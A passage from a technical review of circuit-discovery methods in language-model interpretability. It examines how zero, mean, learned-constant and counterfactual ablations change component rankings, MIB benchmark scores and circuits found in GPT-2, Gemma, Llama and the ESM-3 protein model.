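Optimal ablation is also awkward to combine with EAP, because the best constants depend on which edges remain in the circuit. Li and Janson learn the edges and constants together. Mueller and colleagues include EAP with learned constants in their benchmark, where the scores change with the values supplied.

The choice of reference input can also change where a fact appears to be stored. Li and Janson gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and hid the subject, either by adding noise to its embeddings or by replacing them with a learned constant. They then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token and measured how much of the lost probability was recovered. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while windows centred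 on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average. With noise, no window recovered more than 20.2%, and those middle windows averaged 7.0%. The learned constant locates the fact more sharply, but this isn't necessarily more accurate, since nobody knows where the fact is actually stored.

### A head that matters only when zeroed

A small experiment from 2026 shows that two ablations can give completely different results for the same component. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and found a feature that activates when a word appears for the second time. To find which attention head drives the feature, the researcher ablated that layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 sequences of the form "A B ... A".

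| Head | Change in the feature with zeros | Change with means |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

With zero ablation, head 3 is clearly the most important of the four. With mean ablation, using means over the same sequences, its effect is small and in the opposite direction, and head 2, which seemed irrelevant before, has the largest effect.

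The researcher concluded that the link between head 3 and the feature was an artifact of zeroing, since the head never outputs exactly zero in training. But head 3 may drive the feature through an output that is nearly the same on every test sequence. Every sequence repeats a token, so a mean taken at the final position would contain the repeated-token signal that the feature detects. Wang and colleagues avoided averaging over IOI prompts for the same reason. This explanation would be weaker if the mean came from all positions, because that mean would contain much less of the signal.

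Using an average over similar sequences without a repeated token as the reference would help separate the two explanations. If the feature fell with that reference, the repetition signal from head 3 would be the likely cause. The result comes from one layer of one model, and the effect sizes come from a single run.

### A component that ranks first under three ablations

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, found a case in which the top component stays the same when the replacement value changes. They tested GPT-2 Small on factual prompts and treated each layer's attention heads as one component and its MLP block as another, for 24 components in total. They replaced each component's output at the final token with its value on a donor prompt, a mean, or zero. They chose donor prompts on which the model's margin for the right answer and its layers' contributions were similar in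 size to those on the original prompt.

Their score is the average squared change in the margin, divided by twice the margin's variance across prompts. The table shows two components, and its zero row is calculated from the differences they report.

| Replacement | MLP block, layer 0 | Attention, layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched donor | 0.170 | 0.038 |
| Mean | 0.103 | 0.027 |
| Zero | 0.078 | 0.009 |

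The first MLP block ranked first of the 24 with all three replacements. It also stayed well ahead of the layer 9 attention when Guo and colleagues matched the donors more closely, more loosely or not at all.

However, another zero-ablation ranking in the same study puts this block only ninth. That ranking appears to use the average drop in the margin instead of the average squared change. If zeroing a component raises the margin by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, the average drop is 0 but the average squared change is 4. Guo and colleagues don't reconcile the two rankings, but the different measures probably explain why they disagree. The three-way agreement therefore holds for one way of summarising the effects and may not hold for others.

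To see what information the block carries, they varied what the donor shared with the prompt. When the donor had a different subject and asked about a different relation, such as citizenship instead of profession, the block scored 0.214 and the layer 9 attention scored 0.067. With donors that shared the prompt's relation, the block's score fell to 0.081, nearly level with the attention score, which barely changed. With donors that shared the subject, the block scored 0.172 and the attention only 0.014. Depending on what the donors share with the prompt, the block's score thus ranges from slightly above the attention's to about 12 times as high.

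The agreement doesn't hold on other tasks either. On IOI, zeroing the first MLP block changes the margin more than substituting activations from a donor input does, but for the attention in layers 9 and 10, the substitution has a much larger effect.

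## Finding a circuit with one reference and scoring it with another

Circuit searches usually use reference inputs twice, once to rank the edges and once to score the circuit built from the highest-ranked ones. The two steps can use different references. If a benchmark fixes the reference for scoring, a search that ranks edges with the same reference may score well because it ranks edges better in general, or only because the references match.

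### The circuit track of MIB

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, includes a track for methods that find circuits. Its tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, a set of school science questions split into easy and hard parts. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Some models can't do some of the tasks, so the results cover eleven combinations of model and task.

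Whichever reference the search used, Mueller and colleagues score a circuit by giving the edges outside it their values from each prompt's fixed counterfactual partner. In one IOI prompt, Nick and John visit a car dealership and Nick then offers someone a nail. The partner replaces the second "Nick" with "John", which changes the right answer from "John" to "Nick". For arithmetic, the partner has different numbers.

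They score circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, and include the whole model as a tenth. Each circuit $C_k$, where $k$ is its share of the edges, gets a normalised faithfulness score $f$, with the empty circuit at 0 and the whole model at 1. The main metric is the circuit-model distance (CMD), the area between the faithfulness curve and 1:

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

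Lower is better, and 0 means that circuits of every size match the whole model. Mueller and colleagues approximate the area with trapezoids between neighbouring sizes. This gives each size a fixed weight, which we can work out from the spacing:

| Share of edges in the circuit | Weight in CMD |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.400 |
| 20% | 0.200 |
| 10% | 0.075 |
| 5% | 0.040 |
| 2% or less (five sizes together) | 0.034 |

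The weights add up to about 0.75, so a method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model gets a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits get between 0.68 and 0.75. The two largest circuits account for 80% of the weight, while recovering nothing at every size up to 1% would add only 0.014. CMD therefore mostly tests large circuits, although researchers usually want to inspect small ones.

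A second metric, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the same kind of curve, and higher is better. Mueller and colleagues keep the edges with the highest signed scores for CPR, favouring edges that help the right answer. They keep the edges with the largest absolute scores for CMD, including edges that work against the right answer.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying components that oppose the answer. Adding these components to the circuit early lowers its faithfulness and raises its CMD. However, the whole model also contains them, and a circuit with the right balance of helpful and opposing edges would still have a faithfulness close to 1.

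### Three references for the search, one for the score

Mueller and colleagues ran EAP, the gradient estimate for edges, with three kinds of replacement value: the partner's activation, a mean, and a learned constant in the style of optimal ablation. To save computation, they learned the constants before the search instead of together with the edges. The table compares the CMD scores from their April 2025 preprint with those from the version they published that July. The private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

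| Task and model | Values used in the search | Preprint | Published, public test | Published, private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | Partner | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, GPT-2 | Mean | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| IOI, GPT-2 | Learned constant | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Partner | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Mean | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Learned constant | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
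| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Partner | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Mean | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The GPT-2 result is large and stable. Given CMD's weights, circuits with 10% of the edges or fewer can add at most 0.15 to it if every circuit's faithfulness is between 0 and 2. The circuits found with means have a CMD of 0.29, so at least 0.14 must come from the two largest, whose faithfulness therefore differs from the whole model's by more than 0.2 on average. Even with between a fifth and a half of GPT-2's edges, these circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour when the other edges take partner values.

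The other two comparisons changed between versions. In the preprint, learned constants were slightly ahead on IOI in Qwen, and partner values and means tied on multiple choice in Llama. In the published version, partner values are ahead in both comparisons. Partner values also beat means in all eleven combinations on the public test set and in ten of eleven on the private one. The exception is the easy science questions in Llama, where means are ahead by 0.01.

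Small gaps aren't reliable, though. For IOI in Qwen, the score for means rose from 0.18 on the public set to 0.24 on the private one. On multiple choice in the same model, the score for partner values rose from 0.07 to 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.11 for learned constants. Each of the multiple-choice test sets has only 50 questions.

The two versions also describe the IOI partner differently. In the preprint, a third name replaces the second mention of the subject, which leaves the partner with no right answer. In the published version, "Nick" is exchanged for "John". The IOI scores barely changed between versions, which suggests that Mueller and colleagues corrected the description and not the experiment.

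### Does matching explain the order?

Mueller and colleagues write that they expected partner values to perform better because these values are closer to the conditions of the evaluation and locate more precisely the distinction that the pairs capture. If the advantage comes from matching the evaluation, means should perform better when means fill the gaps during scoring. If it comes from a better ranking, partner values should perform better even then. The benchmark's project page simply lists the result that patching with counterfactual inputs outperforms other common kinds.

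Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation determines the task, so using the same reference for the search and the evaluation plausibly affects the score. In the IOI pair, the two prompts have identical activations before the second mention of the subject. An edge that matters only at those positions therefore gets an EAP score of exactly 0 with partner values. Leaving it out of the circuit doesn't change the result of an evaluation with partner values either, because the partner supplies the same value the edge would have carried. A search with means can rank such an edge highly, which leaves less room in the circuit for edges that do affect the score.

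But using the same reference to find and score a circuit doesn't guarantee a good score. Mueller and colleagues also ran attribution patching on single neurons instead of edges, with partner values throughout. The resulting circuits had a worse CMD than edge circuits found with means in all eleven combinations, probably because including a node adds as much to the circuit's size as including all of its outgoing edges. On the hard science questions in Llama, EAP-IG-activations with partner values scored 0.37, while plain EAP with means scored 0.20.

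The CPR scores show a clearer exception. For IOI in Qwen, circuits found with partner values scored 0.26, about the same as random circuits at 0.28, while circuits found with means scored 0.71 and those found with learned constants scored 0.70. On the private set, the score for circuits found with means fell to 0.34, but those found with learned constants still scored 0.75, compared with 0.27 for partner values.

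The partner values themselves probably weren't the problem, because EAP-IG-inputs used the same partners and scored 1.63. With a balanced set of references, the partner's value is twice as far from the clean one as the mean is, which makes the leading error in EAP's estimate about four times as large. Using partner values may therefore help by matching the evaluation but also make the estimate less accurate. Since Mueller and colleagues ran means and learned constants only with plain EAP, we can't tell how well those references would work with a better gradient.

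The comparison between means and learned constants is nearly free of matching, since neither matches the partner values used in the evaluation. Any difference between their scores must therefore have another cause. On the public test, they score within 0.02 of each other on IOI in both models. On multiple choice in Qwen, learned constants score 0.11 and means score 0.21 on both the public and private tests. On that task, at least, the choice of reference affects the ranking even when neither search matches the evaluation.

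### A model with a known circuit

Researchers can also check a search against a known circuit instead of a faithfulness score. Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer for this purpose, following an earlier project, InterpBench. The model has six layers with four heads each and performs IOI with a simplified version of the published circuit. As in the Tracr experiments, their metric is the area under the curve of true edges found against false edges included, so higher is better.

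| Search | Area |
|---|---|
| EAP, partner values | 0.73 |
| EAP, means | 0.78 |
| EAP, learned constants | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, partner values | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations, partner values | 0.81 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |

With plain EAP, partner values rank last of the three references here, though they ranked first on GPT-2. This fits the idea that some of their lead elsewhere comes from the evaluation. The low ranking may arise because the two prompts in each IOI pair open identically. If the InterpBench runs used the same kind of partner, EAP with partner values would give a score of 0 to any true edge that matters only in the opening, which would lower the area. A faithfulness score based on partner values would be unaffected by leaving those edges out. Nobody has checked whether those are the edges that EAP with partner values missed.

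The evidence is still weak. The three references differ by only 0.05, while changing the gradient method and keeping the same partners raises the area from 0.71 to 0.81. Random rankings should average about 0.5, but the three that Mueller and colleagues drew averaged 0.44, so chance can shift this metric by at least as much as the reference did. There is also only one such model, which is much smaller than GPT-2.

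The known circuit also depends on ablation. The training method swaps activations between inputs and penalises the model if components outside the intended circuit affect the output. The intended edges are therefore correct under swaps from the training inputs, but might not be under another reference.

### Later results on the leaderboard

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track. One team averaged the scores from several existing searches. Another repeated the search on resampled data and discarded edges whose scores changed sign. The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

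None of this changes the comparison of references, because the organisers evaluated every circuit with partner values. The path method can delete a path's effect or replace it with the partner's, and the entry in the results replaces it. The table is labelled as the private test, but its rows for EAP with partner values, means and learned constants are identical to the public-test scores in the published paper, so they don't provide a second measurement.

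On IOI in GPT-2, the best submissions reached a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.03 for plain EAP with partner values. That 0.01 improvement is much smaller than the 0.26 difference between partner values and means within EAP. If most of the 0.26 comes from using the same reference for finding and scoring the circuit, a new search method that used means could be better than the existing ones and still score much worse on this leaderboard.

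In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used the benchmark to test RelP on Llama-3.1. It took the results for existing methods from the MIB paper, so it doesn't add a new comparison of references either.

### Four counterfactuals in a protein model

A crossed design finds a circuit with each of several references, then scores every circuit with every reference. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) uses this design on ESM-3, a transformer trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with mutations. If an experimenter hides one amino acid in one copy, the model can find the answer at the same place in the other copy.

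ESM-3 filled in the hidden amino acid correctly 99.8% of the time in random sequences with an exact repeat, 99.0% in natural proteins with an exact repeat, and 79.0% in natural proteins in which up to half of the repeated segment differs between the copies. The circuit search used only sequences that the model handled well.

Each counterfactual changes the copy that contains the answer and leaves the copy with the gap unchanged. In one of their examples, the hidden amino acid is valine (V), and the table shows what replaces the V in the other copy.

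| Counterfactual | Change to the other copy | In place of V |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Every amino acid becomes the one that most often replaces it in evolution | I (isoleucine) |
| Dissimilar | Half of the amino acids become the least likely replacement | R (arginine) |
| Shuffled | The amino acids change order | K (lysine) |
| Masked | A mask token replaces every amino acid | A mask token |

For each counterfactual, they ranked attention heads and MLP blocks with an integrated-gradient method and looked for the smallest circuit with a normalised faithfulness of at least 85%. The metric was the log-probability of the correct amino acid. They repeated the search on five random samples of sequences.

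Similar replacements gave the smallest circuits, with about 14% of the components for exact repeats and 17% for mutated ones. The circuit for mutated repeats has, on average, 46 MLP blocks and 158 of the model's 1,152 attention heads. Dissimilar replacements gave circuits of about the same size for exact repeats but larger ones for mutated repeats. The circuits from similar replacements were largely contained in those from the other counterfactuals, especially for mutated repeats.

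Cross-scoring checks whether smaller circuits simply reflect an easier test. Isoleucine is chemically close to valine, so the replacement values from similar sequences may still contain information about the answer, which leaves less for the circuit to compute. Pomerants and colleagues scored each 85% circuit with the other counterfactuals and divided the result by the score of the circuit found with that counterfactual. The scores remained comparable, and the small circuits kept high faithfulness even under counterfactuals whose own circuits were larger. An easier test therefore can't be the main reason for their size.

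Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of counterfactual affects how compact a circuit is more than it affects the mechanism. They think similar replacements just rank the relevant components better. A check on single neurons supports this. Of the neurons they found for mutated repeats with similar replacements, 83% also appeared with shuffled ones. Similar replacements might have favoured neurons that respond to biological properties, and the overlap among those was 74%.

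The result is good evidence that, among these four counterfactuals, scoring a circuit with the same one used to find it does not have a large effect. The small circuits' scores under other counterfactuals are the most informative, because a large circuit that contains a small one should also score well under the counterfactual used to find the small one. However, even the small circuits include nearly all the MLP blocks, so the experiment could miss differences between the counterfactuals that involve those blocks.

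All four counterfactuals also remove much the same information, since each disrupts the match between the two copies and keeps the rest of the protein. None uses a mean, a constant or unrelated text. In MIB, the searches differ both in the kind of replacement value and in what it preserves. Similar results across the four counterfactuals therefore don't imply that a circuit found with means would work with values from a counterfactual input.

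Compactness may also account for part of the MIB results. A search with means could find the same edges as a search with partners but rank some of them lower, which would raise its CMD even if the mechanism were the same. For GPT-2, it would have to rank some of those edges very low, because the circuits found with means still fall well short when they contain between a fifth and a half of all edges.

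### A crossed table for language models

MIB fills in only one column of the table that Pomerants and colleagues completed for ESM-3. To see why a second column matters, write $A_P$ for the lead of partner-based circuits over mean-based ones when partner values fill the gaps, and $A_M$ for the same lead when means do. Suppose that the lead has two parts, a difference $q$ in how well the searches rank edges and a bonus $b$ for whichever search matches the evaluation. Then

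$$A_P = q + b, \qquad A_M = q - b$$

and therefore

$$q = \frac{A_P + A_M}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{A_P - A_M}{2}$$

For IOI in GPT-2, the published public-test scores give $A_P = 0.29 - 0.03 = 0.26$. Nobody has published $A_M$, so the table shows what three possible values of it would mean.

| Lead when means fill the gaps | Better ranking ($q$) | Bonus for matching ($b$) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |
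| 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| −0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |

Partner values are the better choice in the top row, whichever reference the evaluation uses. In the bottom row, switching the evaluation to means would reverse the benchmark's ranking of references.

The calculation assumes that the bonus is equally large in both columns and that the two evaluations use the same scale. Normalising puts them on a common scale only if the contributions of different components roughly add up. It would therefore be safer to also compare the order of the searches within each column and to include random circuits in every column. A third evaluation, such as one with random donors of the same format, would help because it matches neither search exactly. A search that ranks edges better in general should still do better in that evaluation.

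The searches should also differ only in their reference. EAP-IG-activations would be better than plain EAP because it can work with means and is less affected by the distance to the replacement value. Repeating each search on redrawn prompts would show whether one circuit's lead over another exceeds the usual variation between samples.

Such a table wouldn't need many new searches. With three search references, three evaluation references and nine circuit sizes, each combination of task and model needs 81 circuit evaluations. Where Mueller and colleagues ran all three searches, they have already done 27 of these, and the other 54 would reuse the same circuits with different replacement values.

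A large bonus for using the same reference in the search and the scoring wouldn't make MIB's scores wrong. If the question is how GPT-2 distinguishes a prompt from its partner, a search that uses partner values should score higher for finding the edges that do this. The bonus would matter to someone who chose a search method from the leaderboard and then tested the circuit with a different reference, such as the general-text means that Gao and colleagues used for their weight-sparse models.
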